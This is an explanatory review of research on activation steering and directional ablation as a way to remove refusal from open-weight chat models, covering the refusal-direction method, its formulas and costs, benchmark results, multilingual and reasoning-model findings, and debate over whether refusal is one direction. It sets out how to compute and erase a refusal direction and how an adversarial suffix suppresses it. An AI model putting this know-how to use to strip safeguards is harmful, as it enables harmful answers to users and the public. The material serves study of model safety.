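# Activation steering as an attack on safety training in open-weight models

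## Safety training, open weights and activation steering

Activation steering changes a language model's output by altering its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. It does not change the user's request or the model's stored parameters. Researchers developed it to study models and to adjust properties such as topic and tone, but it can also make a chat model answer a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. Steering requires access to the model's computation, which users of commercial chatbots normally lack. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, has full access.

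### How a model comes to refuse

A developer first trains a language model on a vast body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The model acquires knowledge from that text, including information about fraud and poisons. At this stage it continues whatever text it is given, and does not yet consistently answer questions or refuse to answer them.

Fine-tuning teaches the model those habits by continuing its training on a much smaller and more selective set of material. In supervised fine-tuning, the material is example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a polite refusal. Training on them adjusts the parameters to make a refusal a more likely continuation of such a request. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training moves the chat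 model towards answers that score well. If the raters preferred answers that refused harmful requests, refusals become more likely. Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches the model, among other things, to refuse such requests.

Neither procedure deletes the earlier knowledge. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) describes the unsafe capabilities of a safety-trained model as "merely suppressed, not erased". That fits how the training works, since the training signal depends on what the model writes and doesn't directly remove the underlying knowledge.

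### What a download adds

The user of a hosted chatbot sends text to a company's servers and gets text back. The company can filter both, keep logs and close accounts. If it finds a weakness, it can patch the model or withdraw it.

These controls don't apply to a downloaded copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert assessment backed by some thirty governments, points out that people can use and modify open-weight models without the original developer's oversight. A content filter is a separate program that runs beside the model, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) observes that whoever holds the model can trivially disable the filter. The holder can also fine-tune the model on new examples until it stops refusing. According to the same paper, people have already released thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically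 to disable safeguards. Once a model is released, nobody can recall the copies.

How much this matters depends on who downloads the model and what the model can do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users will lack both the skill and the incentive to remove safeguards, but highly motivated actors are a concern, and they may also use an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes advanced open-weight models as only several months behind the best proprietary systems. Much of the experimental work on steering and refusal used smaller, older models, mostly from 2023 and 2024 and with at most 72 billion parameters, so its exact figures may not apply to current models.

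Activation steering is one of several ways to remove refusal from an open-weight model, and people were already removing it by fine-tuning. Steering differs in that it requires no retraining and that its successes and failures are evidence about how a model represents refusal.

### Activations and directions

Inside the model, each token of the text becomes a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model that early steering experiments used, the list has 1,600 entries. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and the values it takes at a given layer are the token's activation there. Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it. In simplified form, the account that Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, give of this step is

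x_next = x + a + m

where x is the token's vector on entering the layer, a is the output of attention (the mechanism that brings in information from earlier tokens) and m is the output of a small network that processes each token separately. The running total is the residual stream. Because layers add to the stream and do not overwrite it, an early contribution stays available to every later layer unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

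Steering exploits this design. Later layers receive only the sum, so a vector that a person adds to the stream reaches them in the same form as one that an earlier layer added.

Many researchers suspect that models represent concepts as directions, and the choice of vector depends on this idea. A list of 1,600 numbers is also a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions, and one can move through that space in a given direction, as one can move north on a map. If they are right, how far an activation lies along the direction for positive sentiment, for example, indicates how strongly positive sentiment is present. Arditi and colleagues call the idea "widely hypothesized" and cite work on truth, humour, sentiment, language and topic. Some researchers find such directions by comparing activations on contrasting texts. Others use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits each activation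 into a small number of active parts. People can often label a part, and its direction is called a feature.

The hypothesis is a simplification, though probably a useful one. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes instead that activations fall into regions, or basins, associated with particular languages or behaviours. In one experiment, pushing only the first activation of a reply to a harmless question into the refusal basin produced a refusal, and the activations of the following tokens fell in that basin too. If this is right, the effect of a push depends on whether it crosses into another basin, and two pushes of equal size could have different effects. The directions would still exist, but distance along them would predict behaviour less reliably than the hypothesis implies.

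### The steering formula

In its basic form, steering is one addition:

x' = x + αv

Here x is a token's activation in the residual stream at some layer. The steering vector v has as many entries as x and points along the direction of interest. The number α sets how far to move x along v, with positive values strengthening the concept and negative values weakening it. The result, x', replaces x, and the remaining layers compute from it. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) scale v to length one, so α alone sets the strength of the intervention.

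In a toy model with only two numbers per token, the first might track how formal the text is and the second how cheerful. With x = (3, 1), v = (0, 1) and α = 2, the steered activation x + αv is (3, 3), which is as formal as before but more cheerful. In real models, a concept's direction usually spreads over many entries, and the directions for different concepts can overlap, so steering along one may also partly steer along another.

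Steering adds the same vector v at successive tokens, whatever the text is about. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies this as a major limitation because the formula doesn't adjust for how much of the behaviour is already present, so the same addition can be too large for one activation and too small for another. A large enough steering strength α also degrades the text and eventually turns it into nonsense. The original behaviour returns when the additions stop, since the parameters never changed.

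Directional ablation, a close relative of steering, subtracts from each activation its component along a chosen direction. Arditi and colleagues used it to identify a refusal direction, which suppresses refusal when removed and causes it when added.

### Where steering came from and what people use it for

Before steering was applied to chatbots, researchers had found that they could add a smile to a generated face by moving along a direction in the image generator's internal space. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues used a numerical search to extract steering vectors from a language model. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, computed a vector by subtraction instead. They ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate" separately, subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added the result while the model continued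 some other text. The model had originally completed an opening about hating someone with an insult, but with the vector added it produced a declaration of love. With a vector for weddings, more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions at the best setting mentioned the subject, compared with about 2% without it.

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) place such methods in a wider programme of reading and control. Reading means locating the representation of a concept such as honesty, and control means changing that representation to change behaviour. A direction may predict a concept very well even though steering along it has little effect, so Zou and colleagues treat successful interventions as stronger evidence than prediction alone. They also ask what happens when one removes a representation entirely and then restores it.

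*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) then took an important step for the question of safety training by testing steering vectors on Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had fine-tuned for safety. To reduce noise, the researchers averaged the difference in activations over many pairs of contrasting examples. Refusal was one of the seven behaviours they tested. On 50 multiple-choice questions not used to build the vector, the 13-billion-parameter version gave the refusing answer an average probability of 0.78. Subtracting the refusal vector lowered this to 0.56 and adding it raised it to 0.86, while scores on a general knowledge test changed little. This showed that a simple vector can make a safety-trained model more or less inclined to refuse. The result is little evidence about danger, however, because choosing between two printed answers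 is quite different from writing out harmful instructions.

Most uses since then have not been attacks. Developers can steer a model to adopt a style or persona, produce machine-readable output, or refuse fewer harmless requests. *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* (2026) uses steering to make a model answer in a chosen language, but warns that editing activations may make outputs less stable and limits its intended use to research. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that steering often failed with rules such as starting every sentence with a vowel, while hallucination, deception and power-seeking were among the easiest behaviours to amplify.

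Steering can also be used to improve safety. Goodfire, a model interpretability company, ran a hosted interface that let customers turn labelled features up or down. The company promoted the idea of turning up a model's refusal feature on detecting a jailbreak prompt, which is written to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. Goodfire deprecated the interface in February 2026, according to the conference organiser AI Engineer.

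### Who steers, and who attacks

Work on steering and safety covers three situations that are often confused. They differ in who controls the activations and what protection remains around the model.

Arditi and colleagues study the simplest case, in which someone who holds the weights deliberately removes refusal. The holder can inspect every activation, try as many interventions as time allows and omit any filter. No provider can block the attack, so the model's own resistance is the only defense.

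A customer who steers a hosted model through an interface has less control than someone with the weights, because the weights stay on the provider's servers and the provider decides what the customer may adjust. Goodfire said it removed features associated with harmful content from its interface, filtered inputs and outputs, and gave safety researchers access to the removed features on request. Someone with the weights could skip all of these steps. These measures also offer less protection than they appear to. Korznikov and colleagues obtained harmful answers through a public interface by steering with a feature that had an innocent label, which a customer might also do by accident.

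In the remaining case, the person who steers the model is not the attacker. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, consider a developer who adds a fixed vector for a useful purpose and then offers the steered model to the public. The attacker sees only text, cannot change the vector and may not know that it exists, but can send jailbreak prompts and revise them based on the replies. In the paper's tests, a vector for compliance cut Gemma-7B-it's refusals of 100 harmless requests from 18% to 1%, but it also made the model less resistant to harmful requests.

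Xiong and colleagues ran their experiments on open-weight models, as almost everyone in this field must, but a company that steers its own closed model could also run into the danger they describe. By contrast, deliberately removing safety training requires access to the weights, so a company can largely prevent it by keeping them private. Applying a finding from one of these settings to another therefore requires an argument.

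### How researchers score safety

Measuring any of this requires a set of harmful requests and a rule for scoring the answers. JailbreakBench has 100 requests in ten categories, including fraud and economic harm. HarmBench is larger. Xiong and colleagues used its full set of 400 requests, and Arditi and colleagues used a test set of 159. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, as scored by a judge model. With only 100 requests, each answer changes the rate by one percentage point, and a gap of a few points between two models may be due to chance.

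The simplest way to detect refusals is to search answers for stock phrases. Arditi and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list they compiled, which included "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". They acknowledged that this method doesn't measure whether the answer is coherent or contains anything harmful, so they added a second score from a model fine-tuned to detect harmful content.

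An answer can contain neither a refusal nor harmful help, or it can contain both. Heavy steering can reduce an answer to repetition or gibberish, which phrase matching records as a failure to refuse because it contains no apology, even though it helps nobody. A model can also say that it will not do what the user asked and then do it, a pattern that Korznikov and colleagues observed under steering and named disclaimer-then-compliance. A phrase list may well mark such an answer as a refusal and miss the harmful help that follows.

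Judge models deal with much of this but make their own errors. HarmBench includes a classifier that decides whether an answer is both harmful and relevant to the original request. Korznikov and colleagues had their judge count incoherent answers as safe. When they checked it against human ratings, 94% of the answers it called harmful were harmful. This figure, the judge's precision, does not measure how many harmful answers it missed. A judge that only reads text also cannot establish that a set of instructions would work, so it can count a fluent but useless recipe as a successful attack.

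Test conditions also affect the score. HarmBench specifies that each model be tested with its default system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. This makes sense for a hosted product, but someone who has the weights can delete those instructions, so Arditi and colleagues report results with and without them. Xiong and colleagues also distinguish between sending the benchmark's requests as written and letting an automated attacker rewrite each one repeatedly. The second procedure has higher success rates because it gives the attacker many attempts.

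The same percentage can mean different things in different studies. Xiong and colleagues measure how many harmful requests succeed with one fixed steering vector. In their main survey, Korznikov and colleagues average across a thousand vectors as well as across the requests, so a rate of a few per cent could reflect many vectors that do nothing and some that defeat refusal on a good part of the benchmark.

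## Removing refusal by erasing one direction

In 2023, Panickssery and colleagues found that subtracting a refusal vector made Llama 2 Chat less likely to choose the refusing answer when given two options. In work presented at NeurIPS in 2024, Arditi and colleagues tested the stronger claim that a chat model's refusals depend so heavily on one direction that removing it makes the model write out the harmful answer. The claim held up well on the thirteen models they tried, and later studies of refusal have reused their method or disputed their interpretation of it.

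### Computing the direction

The calculation starts from two lists of requests, one harmful and one harmless. Arditi and colleagues used 128 of each. They ran a model on every request, recorded its activations and averaged them within each list. If μ is the average for harmful requests and ν the average for harmless ones, the direction is

r = (μ − ν) / ‖μ − ν‖

The numerator is the difference in means, the vector from the harmless average to the harmful one. The denominator is that vector's length, so the result has the same direction but a length of one.

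Suppose a model had three numbers per token, with μ = (4, 5, 1) and ν = (1, 1, 1). The difference is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, so r = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

A request about poison and a request about pancakes differ in topic, length and phrasing as well as in harm. Averaging over many requests cancels most of the incidental differences and leaves what consistently separates the harmful requests from the harmless ones. This may not be refusal. If the harmful requests also tended to be longer, r would partly track length. Calculating r therefore can't show that it affects the model's behaviour, so the researchers test this by changing activations along r.

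Activations differ from layer to layer, so each model yields many candidate directions. The researchers tried the candidates on requests that they left out of the final tests, then kept one direction per model.

Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing usually requires harmful answers to train on, whereas this calculation needs only the requests. Arditi and colleagues estimated that the computing costs less than five dollars for a model with 70 billion parameters. They accepted that the method makes removing safeguards slightly easier, but argued that it does not substantially change the risk of releasing weights because fine-tuning is already available.

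### Erasing compared with adding

Directional ablation removes from an activation x whatever part of it lies along r:

x' = x − r(r·x)

The dot product r·x multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the results. Because r has length one, the sum is how far x extends along r. Multiplying r by this distance gives the part of x that lies along r, which the formula subtracts from x.

With r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and x = (2, 1, 3), the dot product is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 2. The part of x along r is therefore 2r = (1.2, 1.6, 0), and subtracting it from x gives x' = (0.8, −0.6, 3). x' has no component along r, since 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0 × 3 = 0. The third entry is still 3 because the third entry of r is 0.

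The formula removes an activation's entire component along r. The larger that component, the more the activation changes, and an activation with no component along r stays the same. Adding a vector instead shifts every activation by the same amount. In the toy model, erasing r turns both averages, μ and ν, into (0.16, −0.12, 1), because they differed only along r. Subtracting the whole difference (3, 4, 0) moves μ exactly onto ν, but it also moves ν to (−2, −3, 1), where activations from ordinary text may never fall. Arditi and colleagues found that subtraction also suppressed refusal, but it made the models worse at predicting harmless text than erasure did.

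Every layer adds to the residual stream, so a later layer could write the erased component back in. The researchers therefore erase it from every activation. Someone who holds the weights can also achieve the same effect permanently by editing them so that no layer writes along r.

The formula sets the component along r to zero, which may not be a neutral value. In the toy model the harmless average has a component of 1.4 along r, so erasure moves it only slightly. If the component were 14, erasure would move harmless activations far from where they normally lie. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* treats erasure and addition as cases of a more general edit, which can set the component to a reference value other than zero. In its experiments, methods that use zero as the reference sometimes reduce a model's output to nonsense, while the general edit still steers it successfully. So if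 erasure fails on a model, that model may still represent refusal along a direction, and the edit may have used the wrong reference value.

### The thirteen models

The models range from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and come from five families: Alibaba's Qwen, 01.AI's Yi, Google's Gemma, and Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. Their developers trained some by fine-tuning on examples and others with human preferences. A quirk in one company's training could not easily produce the same result in all five families.

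Arditi and colleagues tested erasure on the harmful requests in JailbreakBench. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them. Erasing the direction sharply reduced refusals in every model, and the models wrote answers that the safety classifier judged unsafe.

To check whether erasing the direction had stopped refusals simply by damaging the models, the researchers also ran the opposite test. They added the direction while the models answered 100 harmless requests from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. The models refused nearly all of them. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga. Damage alone is unlikely to produce fluent refusals, so the two tests together make a much stronger case that the direction controls refusal than either would alone.

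The researchers then measured attack success rates on 159 requests from HarmBench, using models with the direction permanently erased:

| Model | With default system prompt | Without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The system prompt made a difference of only seven requests out of 159 on Qwen 7B, which may be chance, but a difference of 91 on Llama 2 7B. This is probably because Llama 2's default prompt contains lengthy instructions to avoid harmful, unethical and dangerous content, whereas Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant. Erasure seems to have removed the tendency to refuse that came from fine-tuning, but not the ability to follow instructions, including a standing instruction to avoid harm.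 The larger Llama 2 models complied even less often under the prompt, perhaps because larger models tend to follow instructions better, though three models are too few to establish this.

The right-hand column applies to someone who holds the weights and can delete the prompt. Between a fifth and two-fifths of the requests in that column still failed. These failures are not necessarily refusals, since the classifier also rejects harmless or irrelevant answers, and a small model may not know enough to answer the request.

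Arditi and colleagues also compared these figures with the success rates of jailbreak prompts. On the Qwen models, erasing one direction succeeded about as often as attacks that search for a separate adversarial text for each request.

### What erasure costs

The researchers ran the permanently edited models on standard tests to check whether they had lost competence along with their refusals. The tests were MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects), ARC (school science), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). A model that had lost its competence would be of little use to an attacker, and it would be weak evidence about refusal because the edit would have changed so much else.

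Erasing the direction hardly changed most of the thirteen models' scores on MMLU, ARC and GSM8K. Llama 3 70B, for example, went from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU, from 71.8% to 71.5% on ARC and from 91.2% to 90.8% on GSM8K. Qwen 7B and Yi 34B were exceptions, with some changes too large to be explained by sampling error. The largest drop was 6.3 points, for Qwen 7B on GSM8K. That result does not overturn the general finding, but it shows that removing refusal this way can also reduce a model's other abilities.

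TruthfulQA scores, by contrast, fell consistently. Llama 3 70B lost 2.3 points, and the largest model in each of the other families lost between 1.0 and 3.5. Arditi and colleagues point out that the test covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss. A model that refuses less often may also go along with false premises more often.

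Later experiments suggest that part of this loss comes from how the direction is estimated. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) repeated the erasure on seven models, six of them newer, and found TruthfulQA drops of 3.0 to 8.3 points. They then searched for a direction by numerical optimisation, which let them penalise changes to the model's answers on harmless requests. Erasing the optimised direction suppressed refusal about as well and cut the TruthfulQA loss by 40% on average. The difference in means apparently includes components that have little to do with refusal, and erasing it removes those too. The remaining losses of 1.8 to 4.4 points may occur because refusing and resisting falsehoods really do overlap in the model, or because the optimised direction is still imperfect.

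Standard tests can also completely miss changes other than the loss of refusal. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, forced models to begin a reply with words that led into a harmful answer, let them continue, and then asked whether they had meant to say it. Qwen3-14B said it had meant 12.7% of these forced replies, 74.1 percentage points below its rate for ordinary replies. After the researchers erased the refusal direction, the gap nearly disappeared in all six models they edited. Yet accuracy on MMLU, a standard test, stayed within 2.1% of its original value throughout.

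The link between this side effect and the refusal direction is convincing for some of the models and doubtful for others. Nguyen and colleagues also erased random directions, and this closed part of the gap on the four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. On Qwen3-14B, it closed about as much of the gap as erasing the refusal direction did. On Gemma 3 27B, however, erasing random directions left the gap near its original size, while erasing the refusal direction nearly closed it.

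### An adversarial suffix acts on the same direction

Some jailbreak prompts add an adversarial suffix to a harmful request. An automated search produces this suffix, which is often meaningless to a human reader. Arditi and colleagues asked whether such a suffix works by acting on the refusal direction they had found.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" examines one adversarial suffix that was effective on Qwen 1.8B, the smallest model in the study. The model received requests it normally refused, each in three forms: alone, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. The cosine similarity between the model's activations and the refusal direction was high for the bare requests and stayed high with the random string. With the adversarial suffix, it dropped to about the level of harmless requests.

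A few attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention within a layer, normally contribute most of the refusal direction. When the suffix was present, these heads contributed less, and their attention shifted from the harmful request to the suffix. The suffix thus seems to work by drawing their attention away from the words that would otherwise lead to a refusal.

The observation connects two attacks that look unrelated, one on the model's internals and one on its input. It is only a correlation, since the suffix may also change other things that matter. But the erasure results make a causal reading plausible, because they show that suppressing this direction is enough to make the model comply. The main weakness is that the researchers tested only one suffix on one small model, so it is unclear whether other jailbreak prompts work in the same way.

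### What the direction represents

Arditi and colleagues named the refusal direction for its effect on the model when they erased or added it, and they do not claim to know what it represents. They suggest it might represent harm or danger, or might have no straightforward interpretation.

The harmful requests were also the ones that the models refused, so the difference in means combines harmfulness with refusal. The data therefore could not show which of the two the direction r represents. If r represents harmfulness, a model without it may treat a harmful request as harmless. If r represents only refusal, the model may still represent the request as harmful but answer it anyway, and a monitor that reads its activations might still detect the attack.

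The researchers also caution that their results may not extend to models they did not test, especially larger ones and proprietary frontier models. They say their method of extracting the direction relies on heuristics and is probably not the best available, and they offer the paper as an existence proof that such a direction can be found. They used several measures of a chat model's coherence because they consider each one flawed in some way.

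The result for r shows that erasing one direction can remove refusal, and Wollschläger and colleagues report that other directions also work. The ease of the removal does not by itself establish that safety training is shallow, because that depends on what "shallow" means.

### Later models and other languages

Researchers have repeated the erasure on most of the successors to the original models. Wollschläger and colleagues tested Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. For many models, especially Qwen 2.5, most of the candidate directions they computed from averages were unusable because their side effects were too large. The method still worked because at least one candidate was usable, and an attacker needs only one. But the number of unusable candidates complicates any claim that the average difference simply is the model's representation of refusal.

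Nguyen and colleagues extended the work to Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. After erasure, four models became substantially more likely to continue a harmful answer that the researchers had begun for them. In Gemma 3 12B, the search found no direction that removed refusal without disturbing harmless answers too much, and the attack success rate rose only marginally. The model may represent refusal in a more complicated way, or a better search might have succeeded. Erasure did work on Gemma 3 27B, so the obstacle is probably not a general feature of how Google trained these models. Using a different kind of measurement, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that a single direction captures 73.5% to 79.7% of refusal directions for harmful requests in Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 models. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

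Arditi and colleagues worked in English. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated the harmful and harmless requests into thirteen other languages, computed the direction from the English versions and erased it while the models answered in each language. Compliance with harmful requests rose substantially in all fourteen languages, in models from the Yi, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai requests also worked, bringing compliance to nearly 90% or higher in every language in which the models had reliably refused before.

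Yoruba was the outlier, with Llama 3.1 8B complying with 82.9% of harmful requests even before any intervention, against 1.9% in English. Gemma 2 9B started lower, at 57% in Yoruba, but erasing the English direction raised its compliance to 87%. Wang and colleagues found that the refusal directions for different languages run roughly parallel, which explains why a direction taken from one language works in another. They also found that the models often separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English, so a harmful request in such a language may not move the activation far enough along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal, even though the direction exists.

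Yoruba was the only language with little training data in that study, so the results could not support a general claim about such languages. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on Qwen 2.5 14B. Directions from languages in which the model refuses reliably, or at least partly, transferred broadly, while those from languages in which it barely refuses did not reliably change refusal in any language tested. This is expected, because if a model hardly ever refuses in a language, the difference in average activations used to compute the direction can contain little related to refusal. Ivanova also found that how closely two directions align does not always match how well one substitutes for the other, so a high cosine similarity does not guarantee that erasing one direction will have the same effect as erasing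 the other.

### Models that reason before they answer

The thirteen original models began their answer immediately after the request, but a reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, a passage of working text. If that passage affects whether the model refuses, an edit aimed at the moment before the answer may not be enough to remove refusal.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, first checked whether a model's chain of thought affects its decision to refuse. They took 1,946 harmful or borderline requests, had each of four open-weight reasoning models write up to five chains of thought per request, and drew up to five answers from each chain. Answers that followed the same chain agreed with one another far more than answers to the same request in general, so the models had not always settled the matter before they began to reason. For OpenAI's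 GPT-OSS-20B, the chain almost fully determined the outcome.

The models differed in how early their reasoning determined whether they would refuse. The researchers examined requests that the models refused only some of the time. In a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger R1 model, the opening sentence of the reasoning often decided the result, and two openings with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite outcomes. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had trained to reason about written safety policies, the outcome emerged more gradually. The two models also differ in size, so the training method may not be the cause.

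Yamaguchi and colleagues then computed a refusal direction for each model by comparing requests it had consistently refused with requests it had consistently complied with. This tracks refusal more closely than comparing harmful with harmless requests. Erasing the direction increased harmful compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in the older chat models. It also lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests, typically by 5% to 30% of the original score, whereas MMLU and GSM8K scores in the 2024 work were nearly unchanged. This suggests that refusal in these models is harder to separate from general ability, at least with this method. In at least one case, some recognition of harm survived the loss of refusal. After the edit, GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning still mentioned legal concerns and a suspicious detail in the request, but then supposed that the user might have a legitimate purpose.

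Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the contributions of the activations and the written reasoning. They used the same DeepSeek-trained Llama model and 100 JailbreakBench requests, all of which it normally refused, and steered against the direction rather than erasing it. When they kept the reasoning the model had written without steering and had it rewrite only the answer under steering, it complied with 39% or 43% of the requests, depending on which of two directions they used. With no reasoning, the figure rose to 70%, and when the model also wrote new reasoning under steering, it reached 94%. When they switched steering off but gave the model the reasoning it had written under steering, it complied with 48%.

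A plausible explanation is that the model's answer depends on the reasoning it has already written. Reasoning that favors refusal makes refusal more likely and so counteracts steering, while reasoning written under steering makes compliance more likely. Yang and colleagues conclude that refusal in such a model depends on both the activations and the text, and that this makes it more robust to interventions on activations alone.

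However, this robustness offers little protection against someone who holds the weights, because that person controls the whole process and has no reason to preserve the original reasoning. Refusal almost disappeared when the model wrote everything under steering, which is the condition closest to a real attack. Yamaguchi and colleagues got less reliable results on the same model, but they used a different intervention and different scoring from Yang and colleagues. They graded how specific and convincing each answer was, while Yang and colleagues measured only whether the model complied, so a vague or poor answer could count as a full success in Yang's study but not in Yamaguchi's.

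Refusals are also harder to score with reasoning models. On 50 hand-labelled answers, Yang and colleagues found that a list of stock phrases caught only 36% of the refusals, while a safety classifier caught 84%. A study that relied on the phrase list, as some early measurements did, would have counted most of the missed refusals as successful attacks.

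## Whether refusal is a single direction

The title of Arditi and colleagues' paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, is easy to read as three claims. The first is that erasing a single direction is sufficient to stop a model refusing. The second is that this direction is unique, so no other would do the same job. The third is that the direction means "refuse", rather than "this is harmful" or something with no simple name.

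A direction can be sufficient to switch refusal off without being the only one that does, and neither fact establishes what the direction means. A model could, for example, have fifty directions that each switch refusal off. Later work supports sufficiency fairly well for harmful requests, contradicts uniqueness, and leaves the meaning of the direction partly open.

### Refusals that survive erasure

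Chat models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. A user may ask a text-only model to draw a portrait, say what it did at the weekend, or summarise a document that nobody attached. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these refusals depend on the same direction as refusals of harmful requests.

They assembled eleven sets of requests that a model should decline. Six concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two contain requests that exceed the model's abilities or treat it as a person, and two contain ones that are incomplete or have no definite answer. The remaining set comes from XSTest, a benchmark that puts unsafe requests beside harmless ones that look unsafe. The models were Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

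The researchers selected only requests that Gemma refused, erased a direction computed from safety requests, and counted the refusals that remained. Gemma still refused between 0% and 15% of the requests in each of the six safety sets and the XSTest set, but between 34% and 45% in each of the four non-safety sets. Across all three models, the figures for the non-safety sets run from 11% to 49%, a wider range than the 0.3 to 0.5 given in the paper's main text. Gemma's figures are the most reliable, because Llama and Qwen received the same requests and may have answered some of them even without the erasure. Llama also kept refusing 43% of the requests in one safety set, so its safety refusals are less clearly distinct from its other refusals.

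How much the surviving refusals matter depends on what counts as a refusal. The classifier that scored the answers tends to count a request for clarification as a refusal, and three of the researchers disagreed about such cases when they labelled a sample by hand. Erasure also cannot give a text-only model the ability to draw a portrait. The result is good evidence that models decline requests through more than one mechanism, but weak evidence that safety training has a second defence, because refusing requests that require a body does not hinder an attacker who wants harmful instructions.

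Joad and colleagues also looked for a single direction whose erasure would suppress refusals of every kind. The best one they found for each model removed these shares of refusals:

| Model | Safety, content policy and XSTest | Inability or missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 92.4% | 75.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.9% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.9% | 52.2% |

The paper's summary attributes the overall figures, 69.5% to 87.1%, to a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven sets. According to its appendix, they come from the most successful of several selections of requests, and the selection that worked best on Qwen contained only safety requests. Plain mixtures of the eleven sets removed 27% to 46% of refusals on average. Choosing the best result after the test also inflates the figures, and those for Llama include requests that only a Qwen model was known to refuse. Even so,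 one direction removed most safety refusals and a good part of the others in all three models, so the different kinds of refusal probably share a component, though it is harder to isolate than the summary suggests.

Results from reasoning models limit the sufficiency claim in another way. Yang and colleagues found that steering along one direction reversed nearly all refusals only when the model also rewrote its reasoning under steering. They noticed that the original reasoning stressed ethical grounds for refusing, which the steered reasoning left out. They did not check this in every sample or test the effect of deleting only those passages. Their results come from a single 8-billion-parameter model.

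### Eleven sets of requests and their directions

For each of the eleven sets, Joad and colleagues computed the difference in means between requests the model should decline and harmless requests. If refusal had only one direction, the eleven results should have been nearly parallel. On Gemma, the directions for hate speech and for help with crimes were nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.92. But the direction for incomplete requests had a similarity of only 0.13 with the direction for general safety requests, and was almost perpendicular to the XSTest direction, at −0.06. Typical pairs had similarities between 0.4 and 0.6.

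Each direction came from only 32 requests of each type, so such differences could arise by chance. To check this, the researchers recomputed the directions from fresh samples of the same kind of request. The average similarity between repeats was at least 0.95 for every kind, so the differences between kinds are real. The similarities between kinds are harder to interpret, because ten of the eleven directions use the same pool of harmless requests, and subtracting the same average from each could make them look more alike than they otherwise would.

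Another worry is that the directions reflect the topics of the requests rather than refusal. Requests about crime differ from requests to transcribe audio in many other ways. Joad and colleagues had a language model label the topic of each request and found that the sets shared many topics. Politics and law appeared in all eleven sets, and the most common topic, violence and weapons, made up only 12% of the requests.

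They then rewrote requests to keep the topic but change the natural reason for refusal. A direction computed from safety requests rewritten as requests beyond the model's abilities raised refusals citing the model's limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Directions computed from three kinds of non-safety request rewritten as safety requests had a smaller effect, raising safety-based refusals from 26 to between 30 and 33. Two other rewritings had no such effect. The directions therefore seem to partly track the reason for refusal, though the evidence is uneven.

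When Joad and colleagues added the directions instead of erasing them, the differences largely disappeared. Under strong steering, each of the eleven directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and at least 93% of harmless ones. The researchers conclude that all the directions adjust one shared control over how likely the model is to refuse.

Part of this agreement is a ceiling effect, because a model that refuses nearly everything behaves the same way whichever direction is used to steer it. With milder steering, the directions were easier to tell apart. At one intermediate strength, all eleven made Gemma refuse 91% to 99% of harmful requests, but refusals of harmless requests ranged from 38% to 82%. The directions from the safety sets generally raised refusals faster than those from the non-safety sets. A shared control describes the overall pattern fairly well, but the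 directions are not interchangeable.

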